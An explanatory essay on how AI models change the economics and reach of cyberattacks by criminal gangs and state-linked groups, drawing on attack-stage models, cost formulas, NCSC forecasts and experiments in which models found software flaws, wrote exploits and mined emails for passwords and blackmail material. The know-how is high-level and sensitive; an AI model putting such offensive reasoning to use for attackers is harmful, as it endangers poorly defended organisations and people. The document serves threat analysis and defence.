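# How AI assistance changes who gets hacked and what state-linked hackers can do

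## Attackers, targets and the stages of an intrusion

AI-assisted hacking is the use of AI models to break into computer networks. A model can look for weak points, write the code that exploits them and move through the network, jobs that until recently took trained people days or weeks. The change matters most for two groups. The first is the many organisations, often small or obscure, that had little to fear from skilled attackers because the expected gain from hacking them did not justify the effort. The second is advanced persistent threats (APTs), groups that were skilled and well funded even before AI. They usually work for a state, and they get into chosen targets and stay there unnoticed. The effect of AI on either group depends on how a break-in worked when people did all of it.

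### An ordinary break-in

Security specialists treat an intrusion as a chain of stages, since an attacker who fails at one stage usually gains little from the earlier ones. The Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has 14 "tactics", which an attacker may repeat, reorder or skip.

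*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) works through one case in detail. The attackers are a criminal gang of about ten people who use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment. The victim is a firm with 75 to 250 employees, revenue of $10 million to $50 million and decent basic security. The gang hopes to get about $100,000 and has no significant help from AI.

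The gang begins by scanning the internet for devices with a known flaw, such as mail servers and remote-access gateways. Software does this at almost no cost. Someone then has to read the results, look up what each company earns and decide which ones to try, which is slow. To get in, the gang runs an exploit, code that uses a flaw to gain access, against a device the firm has not updated. It could also log in with stolen passwords. In a survey that Murray and colleagues cite, each of these routes accounted for roughly three in ten ransomware incidents at companies of about this size.

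The first machine a gang breaks into is rarely the one it wants. An ordinary user's account cannot switch off the security software or open the finance server, so the attackers look for a way to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation). They also map the network and move from machine to machine (lateral movement). This is "hands on keyboard" work, because networks differ and a person has to see what is there and decide what to try next. The attackers must also find the backups, because a firm that can restore its files has much less reason to pay. All of this can happen quickly when it goes well. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, gives 29 minutes as the average time from first access to a second machine, and 27 seconds as the fastest on record.

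Scripts handle most of the copying and encrypting. The gang can then threaten to keep the files locked and to publish what it took, and someone has to negotiate with the victim. About 30% of victims who get this far pay. Each of the later technical stages succeeds more often than not (Murray and colleagues put lateral movement at 65% and privilege escalation at 70%), but only about one attempt in ten gets through all of them.

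Spies go through much the same early stages as a ransomware gang, but they don't demand a ransom. They want access that survives a restart or a password change, and they want to take data without anyone noticing. In the SolarWinds operation, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, the attackers were active by autumn 2019. They hid their code in updates to a widely used network-management product and read email inside US government departments until they were discovered in December 2020.

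*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) names vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as the natural barriers that reserved advanced attacks for well-resourced groups. The ransomware gang hardly needs the first two skills, because it uses published flaws and rents its malware, but it lacks enough experienced people to do the work once it is inside. The bottleneck therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a new way in or can use a known one. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that, in attacks generally, automating a step that was never a bottleneck changes little, and automating a bottleneck may only move it to the next step, such as laundering the proceeds.

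### Who the attackers are

Opportunists attack whatever systems they find open. The least skilled of them are "script kiddies", whom Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, describes as people who run tools that others wrote and understand little about computers or security. The number of potential attackers grew as such tools spread. Schneier thinks AI is speeding up that growth, though skilled attackers still get more out of the same models.

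Ransomware affiliates work somewhat like franchisees. An operator supplies the malware and a website for publishing stolen data, the affiliate breaks into the victim's network, and the operator keeps about 20% of the ransom. LockBit, once the largest such business, had around 190 affiliates before police disrupted it in February 2024.

Hacktivists attack for a political cause and seek attention by defacing websites, leaking documents or flooding a service with traffic until it fails. Much of this takes little skill, although states sometimes operate behind a hacktivist name. APTs are more patient than other attackers. They mostly spy, but sometimes they prepare or carry out sabotage. Investigators tie many of them to a government, with varying confidence, and these groups are called state-linked.

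These labels describe motives better than means. For means, much of the literature uses a scale of five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which the research organisation RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its follow-up, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprints the definitions:

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
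| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; insiders |
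| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels rank operations, so the same group can appear at more than one level. A capable gang that launches an untargeted attack is working at OC2 for that attack. Ability rises continuously across the levels, with no sudden step at the boundaries. Murray and colleagues place the ransomware gang they describe at OC3.

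### Flaws, tools and the words for what AI adds

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is a flaw already published but not yet fixed everywhere. Zero-days take much more work, because finding one can take specialists months. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites research which found that turning a flaw into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average, and that a vulnerability researcher's knowledge goes out of date in roughly three years.

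N-days cost criminals far less than zero-days. Once a maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and British agencies cited by Murray and colleagues say that an exploit usually circulates on criminal forums within a week. Four months later, a tenth of devices may still lack the fix. Some lack it for much longer. The Ghost ransomware group, which became active in early 2021 and has had victims in more than 70 countries, got into servers through flaws catalogued in 2009 and 2010. Some criminals do use zero-days, Cl0p being the best-known example, but the security researcher Joshua Saxe observes in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026) that most kinds of attacker are not held up by vulnerability research in most of what they do.

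Attackers have long had automated tools, but those follow fixed rules and exploit flaws somebody has already described. AI agents can adapt to systems they have not seen before, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean a model combined with ordinary software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next move. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets one or more models plan and run attack steps in this way, with little human direction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could fit all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity into the categories of ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, but ATT&CK had no entry for an AI directing the whole chain of steps and changing course on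 its own.

Where a model runs also affects how well its maker can stop misuse. A company that offers its model only over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which makes monitoring harder, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes, and the maker cannot recall the copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, says that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks but that the gap is narrowing.

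Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale, success rate or harm. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which means more attacks and faster ones. Murray and colleagues classify uplift by its result. In their example, a gang makes 200 attempts a year (the researchers' best estimate), succeeds in one in ten, and is paid in 30% of those successes, so it collects six ransoms. Doubling either the number of attempts (volume uplift) or the success rate (efficacy uplift) would bring in twelve. The gang could also collect the same six ransoms from larger and better-defended companies (target uplift).

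Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do with existing tools. A phishing email tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. One written by a model adds to marginal risk only if it works better or costs less than the email the criminal would have sent anyway.

### Why most organisations never met a skilled attacker

In a 2025 British government survey, 43% of businesses reported a security breach or attack in the previous year. That figure includes phishing messages, which a criminal can send by the million. Murray and colleagues suspect that some industry counts are broader still and treat every scan of a network as an attack. Most organisations did not face a capable attacker who spent days on them in particular.

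There were too few such people. Murray and colleagues assume that half of the gang's attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and the remaining quarter take the full ten and may succeed. That averages 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. With six of the ten members on live attacks and the other four looking after tools and infrastructure, the gang could in theory make six attempts a week. They lower this to three, or about 150 a year, because members have to wait on one another. They reached the figure of 200 by weighing this estimate against sparse evidence on past attacks. Hardware and software cost the gang only a few thousand dollars a month, and vulnerable firms are plentiful, so neither limits the number of attempts.

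Murray and colleagues guess that there are about 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide, most of them one or two people. If each kept up the pace of a ten-person gang, together they would make 140,000 attempts a year, enough to reach fewer than one in 2,500 of the world's roughly 360 million small and medium-sized enterprises. The comparison is crude because many of those businesses are too tiny to be worth extorting. But the real pace was probably much slower, since LockBit averaged about three victims per affiliate per year.

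Murphy and Stone add two reasons why there were few attackers. Well-paid software jobs reward the same skills, and the police sometimes catch people. Many firms behaved as if an attack was unlikely. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The security company Irregular calls the assumption behind such habits "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale* (2026).

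An APT has far more money than a ransomware gang, but both are short of skilled people. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Each operation takes 100 experienced people a year and up to $10 million, so a hundred would take 10,000 person-years and at most $1 billion. The US Defense Department alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Later operations are also less expensive because a state can reuse the exploits and infrastructure it has already built, but they still need operators and analysts, who take years to train. Headcounts are uncertain. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Even with that many, presumably of very mixed ability, China would have to choose which networks to assign its best people to.

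AI models can now supply a good part of that skilled labour, cheaply and in many copies at once. This leaves three questions open. The first is whether attackers will turn to organisations they used to ignore or go after their usual victims faster. The second is whether APTs will only run more operations of the familiar kind or also reach harder targets. The third is when the increase in risk becomes intolerable, that is, too great to accept unless someone first reduces it, whatever the technology's benefits. There is disagreement even about how to measure this, since AI companies mostly set their limits by what a model can do, while Murray and colleagues would set them by how much harm to expect.

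## The view that AI ends the shortage of skilled attackers

Whether attackers will now target organisations they used to ignore depends on why they ignored them. Several security researchers think the shortage of skilled attackers was these organisations' main protection, and that AI can end that shortage even if their defences stay the same.

Irregular, the company behind the phrase "attacker scarcity", gives the example of a software firm with 50 employees. The firm runs little risk of an expert break-in because anyone capable of one has more valuable targets. Large companies also rely on the shortage of skilled attackers. Few groups can keep up an operation against a well-protected network, so a security team can plan for a limited number of serious attempts. If AI makes each attempt easier, the small firm becomes a worthwhile target, and attackers can test more of the large company's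 exposed systems at once.

### Targets that experts passed over

Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited software flaws professionally for 15 years, describes a "scarcity of elite attention" in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Experts will put up with learning how a browser draws fonts because it helps them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. They don't bother with a printer or a regional hospital's router. Breaking into one might earn a criminal a ransom, but a reliable attack on Chrome pays far more. Ptacek thinks every IT department in North America counts on this neglect in its planning. He expects exploit developers with AI to stop choosing and "just aim at everything". Many of the neglected devices will be slow to fix because somebody has to drive out to them and press a button.

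In *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, Manheim calls this condition "secure by apathy". His examples include unpatched mail servers, internet-connected clock radios and toy drones. A hacked fridge does little harm alone, but it may share a home network with more sensitive machines, which also exposes any employer that doesn't guard against the compromise of its own staff. Manheim argues that, given enough attempts, a success rate of even a couple of per cent would overwhelm incident responders. This was a forecast, however. He called Anthropic's late-2025 report of a largely automated Chinese operation exaggerated, and said it did not show that unsophisticated attackers could mount larger attacks at scale.

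Schneier is more concerned with who the attackers will be. For most of history, he writes, skill and ability meant the same thing. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that was bravado, but whatever they could do, they had learned to do. A person with a capable model can do damage without learning how. Schneier also thinks that long training instils a code of ethics, which is why very few doctors poison people and very few engineers bring down bridges, though they know how. He doubts that safeguards in commercial models will help for long, since people can share open models that have none.

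The comparison with doctors only partly fits hacking, because ransomware gangs have had the skill without a doctor's scruples for years. It fits better for people who want to cause trouble but never had the patience to learn how. Many of them are not after money, so unprofitable targets attract them just as much.

### Why most attacks never happen

For attackers who do want money, the reasoning starts with a puzzle that predates current AI models. Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet and most were careless about security, yet only a small fraction came to harm in any year. If an account is only as safe as its weakest point, and attackers reliably find that point, far more people should have been harmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) answers that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, across everyone they try.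 A bank customer may use the family dog's name as a password, but finding out the dogs' names for a million customers would cost far more than the few accounts they would open are worth.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks into scalable and targeted ones. Scalable attacks cost almost the same however many people they reach. Once a criminal has the infrastructure, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on a talk by Herley. Targeted attacks need work on each victim, so they reach far fewer people, and the attacker must make up for that by choosing victims worth much more than average. Such victims are rare, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average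 wealth, because the very rich pull the average up so far.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the same choice as one between breadth and depth. They expected large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to let attackers have both, because a model can do the work on each victim that used to need a person. It could, for instance, search someone's social media for a dog's name to try as a password. Herley counted spear phishing, in which the attacker researches the recipient before writing, among the attacks that do not scale. According to a study cited in CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*, 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-assisted spear-phishing messages. Messages written by human experts did equally well, while the rate for generic messages was 12%.

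### The attacker's cost rule

In a later paper, Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, wrote the condition down. The average gain from an attack, counting the failures, must exceed its cost, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. It helps to separate out that last item. A target is then worth attacking when

**p × (V − m) > c**

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the payment, m is the cost of turning access into money, and c is the cost of the attempt. The attacker spends c every time but collects V only if the attempt succeeds. In this simple version, the attacker also spends m only if it succeeds.

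Suppose a small firm would pay $40,000. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Attempt | c | p | m | Expected yield, p × (V − m) | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | $4,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $1,500 | No |
| With AI | $280 | 2% | $10,000 | $600 | Yes |
| With AI, money harder to collect | $280 | 2% | $30,000 | $200 | No |

An AI-assisted attempt is two and a half times less likely to succeed than a human one, but it is still the better investment because it costs 14 times less. With m at $10,000, a human attempt is worth making only if the victim can pay more than $90,000. That is close to the average ransom of about $100,000 that the gang described by Murray and colleagues hopes for. With AI, the minimum drops to $24,000, so every firm that would pay between $24,000 and $90,000 also becomes worth attacking.

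If m, the cost of collecting the money, rises above $26,000, the AI-assisted attempt loses money too, and the firm is safe again. When people did all the work, m made no difference to this firm's safety, because even with free collection the expected yield would have been $2,000, half the cost of trying. Now that an attempt costs so little, the firm's safety depends on m. People who agree about how far AI has cut the cost of a break-in can therefore still disagree about whether small firms are in danger.

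The example also understates the attacker's costs, because it counts m only when the victim pays, and negotiators also spend time on victims who refuse. If 30% of victims pay, as Murray and colleagues assume, a 2% chance of payment means the attacker gets into about 6.7% of the firms tried. Spending $10,000 on each firm breached comes to $667 per attempt, which leaves $133 of the $800 expected ransom, not enough to cover the $280.

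Cheaper attempts also raise the share of attacks a firm must block to deter attackers. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same rule without m, and rearranges it to show that attacking becomes unprofitable once the chance of blocking an attack exceeds 1 − c/b, where b is the benefit of success. If b is the $30,000 left after collection costs, a firm would have to stop 87% of the human attackers' attempts to make attacking it unprofitable, and more than 99% of attempts that cost $280 each.

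Attackers must also find firms that will give in and pay. This is hard to tell from outside, so they rely on clues such as a firm's size or line of business. Herley calculated that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the clues must be 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. He thought that very hard to achieve, and concluded that most people worth attacking escape because nobody can pick them out. An attacker who needs only one success in every 100 attempts can use less reliable clues, which need to be only 100 times as common among the good targets.

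Even so, AI-assisted break-ins remain non-scalable in Herley's sense, since attacking twice as many targets still costs about twice as much. At $280 each, one attempt on each of the world's roughly 360 million small and medium-sized enterprises would cost about $100 billion, so attackers will keep choosing their targets. "Aim at everything" is an exaggeration for breaking into companies one by one, but it fairly describes searching software for flaws, where a single discovery may work on thousands of machines.

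### Cheap attacks on rare software

An attacker who finds a flaw shared by many machines can spread the cost of finding it over many victims. In a simple model by Carlini and colleagues, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An attacker has to understand a program before finding anything wrong with it, whether the program has a thousand users or a million. Software with 10,000 users is easier to attack than software with ten million, but not a thousand times easier. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular products, and so did honest researchers, who get little money or credit for fixing obscure ones.

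To see whether a model could change that, Carlini and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported problems in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real and three were severe. They wrote to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the flaw.

The search cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged that too expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker. For comparison, companies with millions of users were paying an average reward of $501 for reports of a similar kind of flaw. The researchers' argument depended on prices continuing to fall. On another task, picking passwords out of emails, a small model did better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

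Unreliability, a common reason for doubting AI, matters less to an attacker who targets thousands of strangers than to most businesses. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model has reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income. Unreliability matters more to a spy inside one particular network, where a mistake can expose the whole operation.

### Turning access into money

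Herley thought that getting money out of a hacked bank account was harder than breaking into it, though most of the public argument about AI and hacking concerns the break-in. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves needed "money mules", people who accept a reversible payment and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule could make one or two transfers before the bank noticed. The main constraint on thieves was therefore recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords, and stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the account balance. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

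Even without AI, ransomware has since removed much of this difficulty. The criminal no longer has to find a buyer for the data, because the victim wants it back. Carlini and colleagues add that criminals can get ready-made tools for running the extortion, and that Bitcoin made illicit payments easier. Herley's figures mostly concern consumers' accounts in the years around 2010, so they are weak evidence of what m is today for a gang extorting a company, but they do show that m can limit a crime that is technically easy.

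AI may lower m further, or raise V, by working out what each victim would pay to protect. Ransomware treats all victims alike, including those who have backups and so less reason to pay. Carlini and colleagues tested a more personal approach on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A model found more than 600 passwords with over 95% precision, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, which was also wrong much more often. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given each person's correspondence and asked to describe everyone they wrote to, it worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Reading all the mail this way cost several thousand dollars. The experiment shows that a model can find material for blackmail, but it didn't measure how many people would pay, which V depends on.

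In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet operated a real bank's website and entered a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3 in model use. An actual thief would have been stuck at that point, because the bank asks customers to confirm any payment to a new recipient by a second method.

CivAI says most stolen data has gone unused because it was hard to profit from. If AI can pick out the sensitive parts and tailor a threat to each person, criminals may give ordinary people the attention they once kept for millionaires. This is a forecast about m, and cheaper break-ins alone would not make it come true.

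The pessimists' case is clearest when the thing stolen is already money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out cryptocurrency, so a flaw in one may let a thief withdraw the funds directly. In a simulation reported by Anthropic, two AI agents each searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. One of the agents did this for $3,476 in model fees. The margin was thin, but m is close to zero apart from the cost of laundering the proceeds, so any further fall in c adds to the attacker's profit.

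### Why help with the hardest steps is enough

Early tests of AI hacking tended to measure whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion unaided. Irregular considers this the wrong measure because it hides progress on the steps that slow attackers down. Suppose a job takes ten working days, seven of them spent on one step that needs a specialist. A model that cuts that step to half a day lets the same people make nearly three times as many attempts, with a human in charge throughout.

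Similarly, because an attacker has to get through every stage, raising the chance of success at the weakest stage from 20% to 40% doubles the overall chance. The effect is larger for a group that has no specialist and would otherwise have to give up. Rodriguez and colleagues call this the "cost collapse" argument. They propose tracking the cost of attacks the way statisticians track inflation, using a basket of typical attacks that researchers would reprice as models improve.

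How soon AI makes a step of an attack easier depends partly on whether the attacker can practise it. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave agents built on two models from late 2025 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, and asked for working exploits under various protections. The agents produced more than 40. They could work on their own copy of the software, a simple program could check whether an exploit worked, and a failed attempt used only computing time. Moving through somebody else's network is harder to practise, because one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan had less evidence about that kind of work, but he thought models would probably become capable of it if they could learn to manage ordinary company systems.

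If AI only made exploits easier to get, it would do little for a typical ransomware gang, which is limited mainly by the hands-on work of an attack. It would do much more for a state agency that needs a new way into a well-defended system. AI would have to be good at the hands-on work too before it put many small firms in danger from the gangs.

### More victims, and more operations at once

The view therefore contains two predictions, and either could come true without the other. The first is that more organisations at the bottom of the scale will become victims, because cheaper attempts make them worth attacking and people without skill become able to try. For profit-seeking criminals, this requires c to fall and m to stay low.

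The other prediction is that the most skilled teams could run more operations at once. If AI takes over four-fifths of the hours in an operation, a team can run five operations where it used to run one. A faster model does not raise that limit unless people also spend less time on the remaining fifth. Heelan expects that what a state or a gang can do will be limited by how much model output it can buy, rather than by how many hackers it employs. Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect the most skilled attackers to keep an edge for now. They add that AI needs an advantage over people in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker.

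The difficulty of making money from a hack hardly matters to spies, because they don't need to sell what they steal or persuade anyone to pay. A model can also help them read the stolen material. If collecting ransoms became much harder, criminals might leave small firms alone again while states kept expanding their operations.

In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues expected only criminals to gain much from AI. They wrote that states already had the resources they needed, and that the models of the time were worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The second reason was out of date by March 2026, by which time, Ptacek reports, Carlini's team at Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 confirmed high-severity flaws. The first reason is also doubtful, because states too are short of experienced people. If AI let a state get five times as much work out of its experienced hackers,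 it might go after harder targets. It might also attack suppliers, town councils and small firms that no intelligence service had found time for, including some that criminals find too poor to rob.

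## The view that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks

Government cyber agencies and sceptics doubt that easier access to hacking skill will change as much as Ptacek or Manheim expects. The agencies think AI mainly lets attackers exploit old weaknesses faster and in more places, so known defences should still work if organisations apply them sooner. The sceptics argue that a shortage of skill was never the main thing holding attackers back.

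### Old weaknesses, found faster

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has made the agencies' case in the most detail. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes him as saying the rise was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale.

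The NCSC's figures on how break-ins begin fit this account. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, sending phishing messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. State-linked groups often did much the same. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that they frequently used flaws that victims had been slow to patch.

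A security fix blocks an AI agent as well as it blocks a person, but AI leaves less time to install it. If an exploit appears a week after a fix is released and a firm takes two weeks to install the fix, the firm is exposed for seven days. If AI helps attackers produce the exploit in one day, the firm is exposed for 13 days. The firm can get back to seven days without a new kind of defence, but it has to install fixes within eight days of their release.

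The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) share intelligence, and the heads of their cyber agencies issued joint advice on 22 June 2026. Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) lists five measures that are "not new, but are now urgent":

- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside
- install security updates faster
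- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can get into critical systems, and check identities properly
- rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence "fundamentally" within months, and they expected new zero-days. The second measure is useless against a zero-day until the maker releases a fix, but the others still limit what an intruder can reach and how long the damage lasts.

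Official counts of "known" flaws can make faster updating look more effective than it is. CPO Magazine reports that three flaws, in products from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, accounted for 29 of the incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review. Attackers were already exploiting all three when the makers released fixes, so quicker updates would have protected only later victims.

The 88% figure also describes how attackers get in, not whom they attack. A small firm that loses its files to a gang with a stolen password has suffered a familiar attack, even if no gang would have bothered with it before. The agencies' view is therefore compatible with the prediction that attackers will reach organisations they once ignored. The disagreement is over the remedy. Ptacek expects the most trouble in neglected printers and routers, which nobody updates quickly, so advice to move faster helps least with that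 equipment.

### How the NCSC's forecasts have fared

The NCSC has published forecasts about AI since January 2024, using a probability scale that British intelligence analysts share. On this scale, a "remote chance" is 5% or less, "unlikely" is 25% to 35%, a "realistic possibility" is 40% to 50%, "likely" is 55% to 75%, "highly likely" is 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" is at least 95%.

The first forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years. The possible ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

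| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunists, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other social engineering, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
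| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's broadest prediction was that attackers would use AI to improve their existing methods, and this held up. HSToday, a security news site, reports that the agency's 2025 review found attackers doing so, with state groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea using language models to scout targets and avoid detection. However, the NCSC was assessing its own prediction, and "existing methods" could cover most of what an attacker might do.

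The NCSC was less successful in predicting where better attack tools would come from. It thought that advanced uses would depend on good training data, such as large collections of malware, which only a few states might have. But general-purpose commercial models became good at this work without attackers having to train them, and Heelan's exploit-writing agents ran on such models. The agency had allowed for this, judging it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

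For small firms the most important row is lateral movement, because ransomware gangs are short of people to do that hands-on work. By April 2026 "minimal uplift" no longer described what the best model could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected partners, completed a full attack on one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed every time. The NCSC's two-year forecast ended in January, so it may have been right for that period, but its rating for lateral movement was out of date by April.

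In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It said the most significant development would, highly likely, be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits. That forecast came true early. In November 2026 Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC also thought it almost certain that some systems would keep pace with AI-assisted attackers while a large proportion would not. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027.

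The NCSC also said in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Mythos result makes this judgement look weaker, though a simulated network is easier to attack than a company whose staff are trying to remove the intruder. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. Constantin and Martin report that the agency thinks AI will almost certainly act as a "force multiplier" over that period. The agency judges it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028, and also highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. The ransomware forecast will be a poor test of any theory of how AI changes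 hacking, because one attack with some AI in the malware would fulfil it.

The agency's tone has also changed. In 2024 it called the effect of AI on the threat "uneven". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's view in June 2026 that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. By November Horne was describing exploitation at scale as already possible. In early December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency's forecasts have been better about the methods attackers would use than about how soon AI would be good at them, so its 2028 date may be too late.

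### Whether Mythos was overhyped

Some sceptics doubt the capabilities themselves, since most of the claims come from companies that sell AI. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting flaws. It considered the model so dangerous that it set up Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million, to help selected organisations secure important software first. Critics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

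Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and combined about 15 sets of cyber tests, most of them about writing exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The critics had some basis for thinking the two models were close. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models already scored near the maximum, while newer and harder tests showed a gap between them.

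The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free model use. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

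The best-known doubter among practitioners is the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and reported four that were not real. The maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. The result shows that little was left to find in curl, and it is poor evidence about a hospital's router or a browser extension with 800 users, which nobody has examined closely.

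Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws probably came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That still saves people a great deal of checking. Epoch expected successful attacks to increase sharply if such abilities became widely available and organisations did not install fixes much faster, which supports the agencies more than the sceptics.

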